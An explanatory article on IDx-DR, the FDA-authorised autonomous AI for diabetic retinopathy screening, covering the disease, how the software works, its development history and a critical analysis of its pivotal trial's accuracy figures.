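# IDx-DR: autonomous AI diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, its regulatory clearance and its accuracy

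## What is diabetic retinopathy, and what does IDx-DR decide about it?

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, that diabetes causes, usually over many years. It is the most common cause of new blindness among adults aged 20 to 74 in high-income countries, according to the American Diabetes Association's care standards (*Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care*, 2026). Treatment works best early, often before symptoms appear, so doctors have to look for the disease in people who feel well.

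IDx-DR is software that checks photographs of a patient's retinas for diabetic retinopathy. Staff in a primary care office take the photographs, and the software reports whether the patient has retinopathy severe enough to need an eye specialist. No clinician reads the photographs. In April 2018 IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

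### How diabetes damages the retina

High blood sugar changes the capillaries that feed the retina. Blood flows through them less easily, and some close, leak fluid or bleed. The earliest visible signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the capillary walls. Small bleeds follow, along with patches of retina that receive too little blood. The eye responds to the shortage by growing new vessels, which leak and bleed easily. Doctors call this stage proliferative diabetic retinopathy and the earlier stages non-proliferative. The new vessels can bleed into the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye, and scars can then pull the retina away from the back of the eye, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy*, a patient guide from the US National Eye Institute.

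Leakage can threaten sight at any of these stages. When fluid collects in the macula, the part of the retina that gives sharp central vision, the tissue swells and sight blurs. This swelling is called diabetic macular edema (DME), and it can occur even when the rest of the retina shows only modest damage.

The risk of DR rises the longer someone has diabetes. According to the review *Diabetes and the Retina* (2025), 21% of Americans who have had diabetes for less than ten years have DR, compared with 76% of those who have had it for more than twenty. Between these two groups, the rate of proliferative disease rises from about 1% to 32%, and the rate of DME from 3% to 20%.

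Many people with diabetic retinopathy (DR) notice nothing until late. Microaneurysms and small bleeds outside the macula leave reading vision mostly intact, and sight often changes only when a vessel bleeds into the vitreous or the macula swells. An eye chart is therefore a poor way to find the disease, and a person or machine has to examine the retina itself. Lanzetta, Sarao and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental principles of an effective diabetic retinopathy screening program*, cite a study of 1,549 people with diabetes in which below-normal vision identified only 33.4% of those with sight-threatening DR.

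Eye examinations are worthwhile because DR can be treated. In a large trial of laser treatment for proliferative DR, severe vision loss occurred in 15.9% of untreated eyes and 6.4% of treated ones. Doctors now also inject drugs that block the signal that makes new vessels grow, and these are the first choice for most cases of DME that impair central vision. The American Diabetes Association recommends a first full eye examination at diagnosis for people with type 2 diabetes, who may have had high blood sugar for years without knowing it, and five years after onset for people with type 1. It recommends further examinations every year, or every one to two years for people with clear results and well-controlled blood sugar.

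The best-known evidence that systematic screening works comes from England. Its national programme began in 2003 and by 2017–18 was screening 2.2 million people a year, an uptake of 82.7%. By 2009–10, DR was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among England's working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades, according to a 2026 review in the journal Retinal Physician. This is a before-and-after comparison, so better treatment and diabetes care may account for some of the change.

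### The screening gap

The United States has no national programme of this sort. The federal Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion reports that in 2023, 66.0% of adults with diagnosed diabetes had had an eye examination in the previous twelve months. The figure was 64.8% in 2019 and fell to 58.3% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The national target is 70.3%, and the office classes progress towards it as "little or no detectable change".

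Insurance makes the largest difference in these data. Among adults under 65, 66.1% of the insured had an examination in 2023, compared with 35.2% of the uninsured. Age matters too, with a rate of 58.2% at ages 18 to 44 and 79.6% at 65 and over.

Much of the writing about IDx-DR gives a lower figure. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that less than 50% of patients kept to the recommended schedule of eye exams, citing a 2008 federal fact sheet. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, so it isn't safe to read them as a trend. The current gap is about a third of adults with diagnosed diabetes, or millions of people.

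### Where the referral line falls

Researchers grade DR on the ETDRS scale, named after the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, a large American trial. A grader scores about twenty kinds of lesion in each of seven standard photographs of an eye, and a computer program turns the scores into a level between 10 (no retinopathy) and 85 (the most advanced). According to *Classification of diabetic retinopathy* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2022), the scale became the research standard because, in 3,711 untreated eyes, the level predicted the risk of progression to proliferative disease one, three and five years later. The scale is far too laborious for a clinic, so eye doctors use a five-step simplification, the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale.

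IDx-DR checks for more-than-mild DR (mtmDR), which its makers define using the research scale. A person has mtmDR if at least one eye is at ETDRS level 35 or higher, or has DME. Vision-threatening DR (vtDR) is the more serious subset, defined as level 53 or higher, or DME. The table lists the levels, their names on both scales, and the follow-up that the American Academy of Ophthalmology advised in 2017 for people without DME.

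| ETDRS level | Name on the ETDRS scale | Name on the clinical scale | Category | Advice if no DME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No retinopathy | No apparent retinopathy | Neither | Yearly examination |
| 20 | Very mild non-proliferative | Mild non-proliferative | Neither | Yearly examination |
| 35 | Mild non-proliferative | Moderate non-proliferative | mtmDR | More frequent follow-up |
| 43, 47 | Moderate to moderately severe non-proliferative | Moderate non-proliferative | mtmDR | More frequent follow-up |
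| 53 | Severe non-proliferative | Severe non-proliferative | mtmDR and vtDR | Immediate evaluation |
| 60 to 85 | Proliferative, mild to advanced | Proliferative | mtmDR and vtDR | Immediate evaluation |

"More than mild" makes sense only on the clinical scale, where "mild" means microaneurysms alone (ETDRS level 20). Level 35 adds other signs, such as small bleeds, and counts as "moderate" on the clinical scale, although it is labelled "mild" on the ETDRS scale.

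Placing the referral cutoff between levels 20 and 35 is a convention, and countries set the cutoff differently. American guidance is to refer people above level 20 to an eye specialist, while the UK's Royal College of Ophthalmologists recommends referral from level 43, as Lanzetta and colleagues point out. A person at level 35 would therefore be referred only under the American guidance. Studies often report accuracy for "referable" DR, and their figures are comparable only if the studies use the same cutoff.

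### What IDx-DR decides

IDx-DR reports whether it has detected mtmDR in the patient's photographs. If it has, the patient should see an eye care professional; otherwise, the patient should be tested again in twelve months. If the photographs are too poor, IDx-DR gives no disease result.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of DR, according to the agency's decision summary, which is reproduced in full on the page *IDx-DR* by Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy. The labelling is for primary care clinics and for people without visual symptoms. Someone who already knows they have DR should be under an eye clinic's care, where a yes-or-no answer is of little use. The software does not test for diabetes, or for glaucoma and other eye diseases that are more common in people with diabetes.

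A single yes or no leaves out information that an eye doctor would give. A positive result covers everything from level 35 to advanced proliferative disease, so a clinic can't tell from the output alone which patients are urgent. The label therefore instructs physicians to refer every positive patient immediately. A negative result covers both a healthy retina and one at level 20. This matters a little because the American Diabetes Association advises a yearly dilated examination (one in which eye drops widen the pupil) by an eye professional for anyone with any level of DR, and patients can't tell from a negative result whether this applies to them. The association accepts FDA-authorised AI as a screening method but also holds that photographs are no substitute for the full examination. Its chapter leaves somewhat unclear how the two fit together for a patient who has had only negative AI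 results.

### Autonomous and assistive AI

Autonomous AI is software whose diagnostic output people act on without a clinician interpreting the images. With assistive AI, a clinician interprets the images and takes the software's output into account. Muoio's *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* also describes an FDA decision from a few months earlier on Viz.AI, a tool that analyses brain scans for signs of stroke and highlights those that may need a clinician's attention. A doctor still reads the scans that Viz.AI analyses, but nobody in the primary care office reads the images that IDx-DR analyses.

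The distinction depends more on how people use a program than on the program itself. The same software could run either way, and some arrangements fall in between. British researchers tested retinal AI as a replacement for the first human grader in the English programme. Under that scheme, human graders would see every image set that the software called positive but only a random 10% of the negatives.

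Doctors are still involved even though IDx-DR is autonomous. It is a prescription device. A physician receives the result and advises the patient, and an eye care provider examines patients whom the software flags. But no expert reads the photograph before the result comes back, so none can catch a mistake before the patient leaves the office.

### How to score a yes-or-no test

Researchers measure how often such a test is right by comparing its results with an independent diagnosis, called the reference standard. In IDx-DR's pivotal trial, expert graders at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin provided this diagnosis.

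Suppose that 100 people with diabetes take an invented test, and that the reference standard shows 20 of them to have mtmDR.

| | Has mtmDR | Does not have mtmDR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Test negative | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 72 of 80, also 90%.

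A patient who receives a result needs to know how likely it is to be correct. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct, which in this example is 18 of 26, or 69%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct, here 72 of 74, or 97%. So a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity can still be wrong about nearly a third of the people it flags.

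PPV and NPV also depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. If only 10 of the 100 had mtmDR, the same test would correctly flag 9 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the other 90. PPV would drop to 50% and NPV would rise to 99%. A predictive value from one clinic is therefore a poor estimate of the value at another clinic where the disease is rarer.

The table leaves out people for whom the test returns no result. Imageability is the share of people tested who do get a disease result. If 104 people had come and four had received no result, imageability would be 100 of 104, or 96%. IDx-DR's pivotal trial reported a sensitivity of 87.2%, a specificity of 90.7% and an imageability of 96.1%.

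### From the University of Iowa to the market

IDx-DR grew out of the work of Michael Abràmoff, a retina specialist at the University of Iowa. In a Digital Diagnostics statement, he said he was motivated by patients who arrived with permanent vision loss that an earlier examination could have prevented. By 2018, publications on the algorithm spanned almost two decades, and the university had applied for patents on some of the methods, including automatic detection of red lesions in retinal photographs, with Abràmoff as inventor.

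Abràmoff founded a company, IDx, in Coralville, Iowa, to develop and sell the system. According to Medicine Iowa, the university's medical magazine, IDx-DR has been available in Europe since 2013, five years before Americans could buy it. IDx paid for the pivotal trial in 2017, and Abràmoff, the first author of the paper reporting it, was a shareholder, director and employee of the company. The main evidence for the product therefore comes from people with a stake in it. However, the paper discloses these interests, and a contractor locked the software and held the results in escrow so that IDx could not access them during the study.

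The company filed a De Novo request with the FDA on 12 January 2018, the route for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no earlier equivalent. The FDA granted the request on 11 April, and two days later IDx (2018) announced that the system was ready for immediate installation.

IDx bought 3Derm Systems, a Boston firm with AI for diagnosing skin cancer, and by August 2020 had become Digital Diagnostics. In March 2023 the company renamed IDx-DR LumineticsCore (Digital Diagnostics, 2023). The trial paper and the FDA's original decision use the older name.

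## How does IDx-DR get from four photographs to a result?

An IDx-DR examination needs a retinal camera attached to a Windows computer. The FDA's 2018 authorisation covers one camera model, the Topcon NW400, which can photograph the retina through an undilated pupil. The operator doesn't need a background in eye care. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the operators in the pivotal trial had never photographed an eye before and received one four-hour training session.

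### Taking the photographs

The operator takes two photographs of each eye, each with a 45-degree field of view. One is centred on the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the middle of the macula. Much of the retina lies outside these pictures. The reference photographs in the trial covered more than twice the area, so they could show a bleed towards the edge of the retina that appears in none of the four photographs IDx-DR analyses.

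IDx-DR's photographs are also flat, which makes DME harder to find because swelling is a change in thickness. A human grader using such photographs can usually only infer DME from exudates, the yellowish deposits that leaking vessels leave behind.

A program on the clinic's computer prompts the operator for each of the four photographs and sends them over the internet to a server in a data centre, where software analyses them and returns a result to the clinic's screen. The software uses only the photographs, according to the FDA summary reproduced on Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022). It does not use the patient's age, blood sugar or years with diabetes, although the risk of DR rises steeply the longer a patient has had diabetes.

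Each photograph must measure at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, or about 22 pixels per degree of view. One degree covers roughly 0.3 millimetres of retina, so each pixel covers about 14 micrometres. Microaneurysms, the earliest sign of DR, are less than 125 micrometres across, so they are at most about nine pixels wide at this resolution.

### Checking the image quality

A blurred photograph can hide lesions and might lead to a falsely reassuring result, so IDx-DR runs an image quality algorithm before it attempts a diagnosis. Separate detectors check whether the photographs show the right area of the retina and whether the focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. Within seconds, while the patient is still at the camera, the operator learns whether there is a problem with the field of view or the picture quality.

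In the trial, the operator had three attempts to get four good photographs. If all three failed, the operator gave the patient eye drops to dilate the pupils, waited until each pupil was at least 5 millimetres wide or 30 minutes had passed, and then had three more attempts. Just under a quarter of participants needed the drops. If the photographs were still too poor, the final output was "insufficient quality".

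The FDA cleared version 2.3 in June 2022 with a new image quality classifier. This version also marks each photograph on the screen with a green tick or a red cross. Innolitics lists only one other change to the analysis software, an increase in speed.

Once the photographs pass the check, the diagnostic algorithm takes a few seconds to return "mtmDR detected" or "mtmDR not detected". The result applies to the person, so a positive does not show which eye has the disease. The European version reports four grades of severity. Verbraak, Abramoff and colleagues tested it as IDx-DR-EU-2.1 in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Device for the Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

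### Finding the lesions

The diagnostic algorithm first looks for the lesions an eye doctor would look for. It has a separate detector for each kind, including microaneurysms, hemorrhages (bleeds) and exudates. Abràmoff and colleagues do not name a detector for new vessels, the defining sign of proliferative disease, though their list may be incomplete.

Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognise patterns in images from examples. Quellec, Charrière and colleagues explain how these work in *Deep Image Mining for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2016). The first layer of the network slides tens or hundreds of filters, each typically three to five pixels wide, across the picture. A filter is a grid of numbers that gives a high value wherever the pixels beneath it match its pattern, such as a dark spot on a lighter background. Each filter produces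 a map of where its pattern occurs.

The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, so it responds to combinations of patterns. Other layers shrink the maps, which lets later filters take in more of the picture at once. After 10 to 30 layers, the final layers combine the results into a prediction. During training, the network learns its filters from a very large number of examples with known answers, rather than having them designed by hand. For each example, it makes a prediction, and a procedure slightly adjusts the numbers in the filters to reduce the error.

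IDx-DR's developers trained each network separately, using a total of more than a million lesion patches, which are small pieces of retinal photographs, from people with and without DR. In this approach, which Quellec and colleagues describe, the network classifies each pixel by examining the square of the image around it. The output shows where the network has detected lesions, but it is not yet a diagnosis.

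The microaneurysm detector is instead a "multiscale featurebank detector" kept from earlier versions of the software. It compares a spot with a prepared set of features at several sizes.

Detectors can wrongly identify harmless features as lesions. In younger people the innermost layer of the retina is often shiny, and its reflections can look like exudates. Abràmoff and colleagues think this is probably why IDx-DR's specificity in the trial was higher in people over 65.

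### From lesions to a yes or no

A second machine learning model, which the developers trained separately, combines the lesion detectors' outputs into a single result. Finding a lesion isn't enough for a positive result, because a person whose only sign is microaneurysms is at ETDRS level 20, below the referral threshold.

An examination produces several sets of detections for each of four photographs, and there are many ways to merge them. Niemeijer, Abràmoff and Van Ginneken (2009), in *Information Fusion for Diabetic Retinopathy CAD in Digital Color Fundus Photographs*, tried several on 15,000 examinations with the same detectors and found that the choice of method could greatly affect accuracy. The trial paper cites this work as the basis of IDx-DR's method.

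The software compares the combined score with a threshold to produce a yes or no result. A lower threshold would catch more disease but also cause more false alarms. IDx set the threshold before the trial, so it couldn't pick whichever one looked best once the results were in. Clinics can't change it either, so a clinic with few eye specialists nearby can't raise the threshold to send them fewer false alarms.

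### From 2008 to 2016

Researchers often compare versions of such software by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A high AUC does not guarantee good results in the clinic, because the software uses only one threshold there.

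The earliest large test of the Iowa group's software dates from 2008. The review *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases* gives the software's sensitivity as 84% and its specificity as 64%. The software combined detectors the group had already published and took 28 minutes to process one patient's photographs. About a quarter of the missed cases the group examined had large bleeds or new vessels, which need urgent treatment. The researchers concluded that the system was not ready for clinical use.

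In *Automated early detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2010), Abràmoff, Reinhardt and colleagues ran two algorithms on photographs of 16,670 people. One was already in use in the EyeCheck screening project, and the other had won an international competition. Neither algorithm performed clearly better than the other.

The next version, the Iowa Detection Program, did better on photographs of 874 people from French clinics. *Automated analysis of retinal images for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (Abràmoff, Folk and colleagues, 2013) compared its results with the consensus of three retina specialists. The software still relied on image analysis that experts had designed by hand. Abràmoff, Lou and colleagues recall in a later paper that an attempt to learn some of the lowest-level filters from data had brought only marginal gains.

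The large gain came from convolutional networks. Abràmoff, Lou and colleagues tested the new version, IDx-DR X2.1, on the same 874 people and against the same consensus (*Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset*, 2016). The table shows the results at the threshold each study reported.

| Year | Software | People or examinations | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
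|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Combined published detectors | 7,689 examinations | 84% | 64% | 0.84 |
| 2010 | EyeCheck algorithm | 16,670 people | 90% | 47.7% | 0.839 |
| 2013 | Iowa Detection Program | 874 people | 96.8% | 59.4% | 0.937 |
| 2016 | IDx-DR X2.1 | Same 874 people | 96.8% | 87.0% | 0.980 |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable. The two earlier studies used different photographs and different definitions of disease worth referring, and their reference standard was a single expert's reading.

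Deep learning reduced false alarms but not missed cases. The 2013 and 2016 versions both missed 6 of the 190 people with referable DR. Among the 684 people without referable disease, the 2013 version wrongly flagged about 278 and the 2016 version about 89, so PPV rose from roughly 40% to 67%. This is a big difference for a screening programme, since every false alarm takes up an appointment with an eye specialist.

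Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) go further and describe the AUC of 0.980 as statistically indistinguishable from that of a perfect algorithm, given how much expert readers disagree. This claim reflects the limits of the test as much as the quality of the software, because even a perfect algorithm would appear to make mistakes when the experts who define the right answer are inconsistent. The 2010 paper similarly argued that its algorithms had reached the limit of human consistency, but at much lower AUCs of 0.82 to 0.84. Its standard was one expert's reading, and a better standard left more room to measure progress. Even the three specialists of 2013 had individual sensitivities of only 80%, 71% and 91% when scored against their own consensus.

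The 2016 figures also come from easier conditions than a clinic's. The researchers did not take the photographs themselves but used a public collection named Messidor-2. It contains 1,748 pictures of 874 people, all centred on the macula, according to *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*. That is one photograph per eye, half of what IDx-DR requires in practice. The specialists also judged the same flat photographs as the software, so neither could see disease outside the frame. Five of the 2016 paper's seven authors worked at IDx, although the company had not trained the software on these photographs. In the pivotal trial, an almost identical version had a sensitivity of 87.2%.

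### Lesion detectors or whole-image networks?

In the same year, Google researchers took a different approach. Peng, Stumpe and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained networks on whole photographs. Ophthalmologists graded 128,175 pictures for DR, and the networks learned to predict the grades. They were not taught what a microaneurysm or a bleed looks like, so they had to learn which parts of a picture mattered.

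This approach is practical because marking individual lesions takes a lot of expert time, whereas clinics already hold large archives of photographs with a diagnosis attached. Quellec and colleagues add that a network trained this way could reveal signs of disease that doctors haven't noticed, because its training doesn't depend on what people chose to mark.

The whole-image approach was also at least as accurate in the laboratory. On Messidor-2, Google's system had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 93.9%, compared with 96.8% and 87.0% for IDx-DR X2.1. The two teams used different panels of experts as their reference standard, which may explain part of the gap in specificity, but the results don't show that lesion detectors are more accurate.

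The developers of IDx-DR argue that their design is "physiologically plausible" because the human visual system has regions that respond to particular kinds of object, and radiologists appear to use a separate region when they reach a diagnosis. But a system that resembles the brain in this way could still be wrong more often than one that doesn't. A more practical argument is that when the software flags a patient, an engineer can check its work by seeing which detector responded and where, whereas a whole-image network outputs only a score.

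That advantage is real but limited. The clinic doesn't receive the detectors' findings, since the FDA documents list only the two disease results and "insufficient quality" as outputs. Regulators and the company's engineers are best placed to use the findings. Whole-image networks are also less opaque than they once were. Quellec and colleagues trained a network with only a grade for each photograph, then calculated how much each pixel affected the result. The heatmaps located lesions that nobody had marked for the network. However, simpler versions of the method also highlighted false signs, such as dust on the lens, especially near real lesions.

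### Do lesion detectors resist small changes to the image?

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) claim that lesion-based systems are more robust to small changes in the photograph, possibly because their detectors overlap and one can make up for another's mistake. They cite *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images* by Shah, Lynch and colleagues (2018), who made adversarial images from photographs of referable DR by slightly changing a limited number of pixels to make a network give the wrong answer, while keeping the picture as a whole the same. They found that whole-image networks were significantly more susceptible to these images than lesion-based systems.

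This supports a narrower claim than the one in the trial paper. Adversarial changes are deliberate, whereas photographs in a clinic vary because of blur, dust, lighting and patients who move. A system could resist adversarial changes and still perform badly on this ordinary variation. All the original photographs showed referable disease, so the experiment tested for missed cases but not for false alarms. The result may also depend on which network the researchers designed the changes to fool, because an attack usually works best against its original target. Three of the nine authors worked at IDx, and Abràmoff was also an author.

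A study in the FDA's 2018 summary is closer to what happens in a clinic. Three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras of the same model. Half of the participants had mtmDR. The software rejected five sets of photographs, all from one person, because their quality was too poor, which left 235. Innolitics gives the agreement between repeat results as 99.6%. One person received a different result on one occasion. So ordinary differences between sets of photographs rarely change the output. But the study didn't include a whole-image network for comparison, so we can't tell whether this consistency comes from the lesion-based design.

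### Do they resist racial bias?

The developers also argue that lesion detectors reduce the risk of racial bias, because DR produces the same signs in everyone. A doctor who sees many bleeds and new vessels, they reason, will diagnose DR whatever the patient's ethnicity. They cite a 1950 paper by Friedenwald and Day on the blood vessel damage in DR as evidence for the signs. That paper is evidence about the disease, but it predates the software and so could not have tested it.

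Software could perform better for some people than others even if their lesions are the same. The background colour of the retina varies with pigmentation, and a microaneurysm, which appears as a small red dot, may stand out less against a darker background. A detector trained mainly on lightly pigmented retinas might then miss more microaneurysms in other people. This risk depends largely on whose photographs supplied the million training patches, which IDx has not disclosed.

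Tests in different populations are more informative. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening*, a 2019 review by Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, including Abràmoff, cites results in Caucasian, North African and sub-Saharan populations. One sub-Saharan study, *Results of Automated Retinal Image Analysis for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Hansen, Abràmoff and colleagues, 2015), covered 3,460 people in Nakuru, Kenya, and found a sensitivity of 91.0% and an AUC of 0.878 for the Iowa Detection Program. Both are lower than the French figures of 96.8% and 0.937, but the studies differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to ethnicity. They also tested the version without deep learning, so they are weak evidence of how the newer detectors perform.

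Saleh, Wawrzynski and colleagues (2016), in *An Automated Detection System for Microaneurysms*, tested software from outside the Iowa group on 17,850 photographs of patients from six countries and concluded that it was effective across racial groups. This shows that a microaneurysm detector can work across populations, which is encouraging for IDx-DR but does not replace testing IDx-DR itself.

The pivotal trial tested the current design and found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on sensitivity or specificity. However, only 198 of the 819 participants analyzed had mtmDR, and only 12 of the 819 were Asian, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

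The photographs may be a bigger source of unequal results than the detectors. Black participants made up 28.2% of the 819 people in the trial's analysis but 46.6% of the 73 people excluded because a result was missing. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant racial difference between the two groups, but comparing these percentages directly suggests that chance would produce such a gap in only about one in a thousand trials. Some of the 73 had no usable reference grading, while others got no result from IDx-DR. Clouded lenses were much more common among the 73 and may explain part of the gap.

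## What did the pivotal trial test, and what did it find?

Laboratory tests of IDx-DR used existing photographs. The pivotal trial tested the whole system in primary care, where ordinary clinic staff operated the camera, and checked each result against a much more thorough examination. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people who had mtmDR and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. These counts are reliable, but the published claims about them are somewhat stronger than the statistics support, and the documents give conflicting accounts of who was left out.

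### Two examinations in one visit

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices across the United States enrolled 900 people with diabetes who were at least 22 years old and had no earlier diagnosis of DR. The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or lasting vision loss, and anyone with a history of retinal laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery. The median age was 59, and 92.9% had type 2 diabetes. Participants had lived with diabetes for an average of 12.7 years, according to Innolitics.

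Each participant had two examinations in the same visit. In the first, a member of the clinic's staff took the four photographs that IDx-DR needs. These operators were newly trained, but each had to document ten successful examinations before recruitment started.

A professional photographer then dilated the participant's pupils and used a different camera to take a fuller set of images, including four stereo pairs of each eye. The two photographs in a pair are taken from slightly different angles, which lets a grader see depth and judge whether the retina has thickened. The photographer also made an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which uses reflected light to build a cross-section of the retina and measure its thickness directly.

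These images went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which grades DR for many of the large American trials. Three readers graded each eye on the ETDRS scale, and the majority decided the grade. The worse eye determined the participant's diagnosis. Readers assessed the OCT scans without knowing the grade from the photographs.

The trial's main definition of mtmDR used the stereo photographs alone, so DME counted only if they showed it to be "clinically significant", meaning thickening or exudates close to the centre of the macula. A second, broader definition added people whose OCT scan showed swelling at the very centre, with an average thickness above 300 micrometres across a circle one millimetre wide.

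Nobody collecting or grading the data could see IDx-DR's diagnoses. The system sent them directly to Emmes, the contract research firm that managed the trial, while a separate contractor, CCR, held and maintained the locked software. As a result, no participant's care depended on IDx-DR. The trial measured accuracy on a single day for each participant and did not track whether those with disease later saw a specialist.

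Partway through the trial, recruiters began looking for people at higher risk, with an HbA1c above 9% or high fasting blood sugar. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, and it reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months. Doctors diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or above. The protocol had planned this step, called enrichment, to make sure that enough people with mtmDR took part. A statistician decided when to start it without seeing the software's results or the disease grades. Of the participants who could be analysed, 319 came from enrichment and 500 from ordinary recruitment.

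### The counts

Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed all the procedures. Seventy-three of those lacked either a usable reference grading or a result from IDx-DR, which left 819 for analysis.

| | Has mtmDR | Does not have mtmDR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR: mtmDR detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| IDx-DR: mtmDR not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The four accuracy measures can be calculated from this table. The 95% intervals come from the FDA's 2022 summary for version 2.3, which Innolitics reproduces. Roughly, an interval contains the true values that are reasonably compatible with the data.

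| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.4% | 81.9% to 91.7% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 89.5% | 86.9% to 91.8% |
| PPV | 173 of 238 | 72.7% | 66.6% to 78.3% |
| NPV | 556 of 581 | 95.7% | 93.7% to 97.2% |

More than a quarter of the people IDx-DR flagged did not have mtmDR, and about one in 23 of those it cleared had it. The confidence interval for sensitivity is nearly ten percentage points wide because sensitivity was calculated from only the 198 people with mtmDR.

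### Why the headline figures are 87.2% and 90.7%

Abràmoff and colleagues lead with slightly different numbers, a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both come from logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here a correct result. The model adjusts sensitivity and specificity in different ways.

For sensitivity, the model included no information about the participants and applied only a Firth adjustment, which corrects a small bias that logistic regression has in modest samples. Here, the adjustment amounts to adding half a person to each of the two outcomes, so sensitivity becomes 173.5 of 199, or 87.2%. The FDA's 2018 summary calls this figure "corrected for enrichment", but according to the trial paper, the protocol planned no such correction for sensitivity.

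The correction for enrichment does affect specificity. People with very high blood sugar who don't have mtmDR are more likely to have a few microaneurysms or other early changes, which the software may mistake for something worse. Including many such people in a trial would make specificity look lower than it is in an ordinary clinic. The statistical model therefore accounted for whether each person was recruited through enrichment and estimated specificity for those who were not. The adjusted figure implies that IDx-DR wrongly flagged about 9% of people without mtmDR from ordinary recruitment and, by subtraction, about 13% of those from enrichment.

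The difference between 89.5% and 90.7% is small, and 90.7% is a fair estimate for a clinic that tests every patient with diabetes. But the adjusted specificity and the 72.7% PPV apply to different groups of people, so they shouldn't be combined.

### Which cases did it miss?

*Supplemental Tables* (2018), published with the trial paper, lists the ETDRS level of all 819 participants. Abràmoff and colleagues report that IDx-DR flagged everyone at level 43 or higher, so the cases it missed were all below level 43.

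| ETDRS level of the worse eye | People | Flagged by IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 621 | 65 |
| 35 | 137 | 112 |
| 43 and 47 | 45 | 45 |
| 53 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 and above | 15 | 15 |

All 25 missed cases were at level 35, the lowest level that counts as mtmDR. Sensitivity was 81.8% (112 of 137) at that level and 100% (61 of 61) at the higher levels. This is the most reassuring result in the trial, since people at level 35 usually have time for a later test to find the disease. But with only 61 people at the higher levels, a true sensitivity as low as 94% there would still be compatible with a perfect score.

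The overall sensitivity of 87.4% therefore depends on how severe the disease is among the people tested. In the trial, 31% of those with mtmDR were at level 43 or higher. If that share were 20%, sensitivity would be about 85%. Enrichment may have raised the trial's figure, because recruiters deliberately sought people with more severe disease and the analysis did not correct sensitivity for this.

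The severe end of the scale is thinly populated. Retinal Physician points out that advanced disease would typically be rare in a primary care sample of this size, and only 16 of the 819 were at level 53 or higher. (The paper describes all 16 as having proliferative DR, but the supplementary table places one of them at level 53, the stage just before it.)

The trial paper also reports results for vtDR, which needs immediate attention. Based on the photographs alone, 38 people had vtDR, and IDx-DR flagged 37 of them (97.4%, confidence interval 86.2% to 99.9%). More than half of the 38 qualified only because they had DME, including the one person IDx-DR missed, whose retinopathy was at level 35.

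The OCT scans revealed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, but the Wisconsin readers had recognised DME in the photographs of only six of them. Counting the other 13 raises the number with vtDR to 51. IDx-DR flagged 47 of them (92.2%, interval 81.1% to 97.8%). Three of the four people it missed had swelling that only the OCT scan showed. Expert graders had not seen this swelling even in stereo photographs, so IDx-DR, which uses flat photographs, had little chance of detecting it.

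IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19 people with central swelling and 28 of the 29 with clinically significant DME. This suggests that people with DME usually get a referral, but it doesn't show that the software can detect swelling. The software gives one result per person, and most people with DME also have other lesions that would trigger a positive.

Digital Diagnostics amended the protocol in 2023 to analyse detection of DME in about 45 of the original participants, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, *A Multi-center Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*. The entry describes the work as both "retrospective" and "prospective". The reference standard was in place from the start, but by the time of the amendment the data were six years old and the company already knew the trial's overall results.

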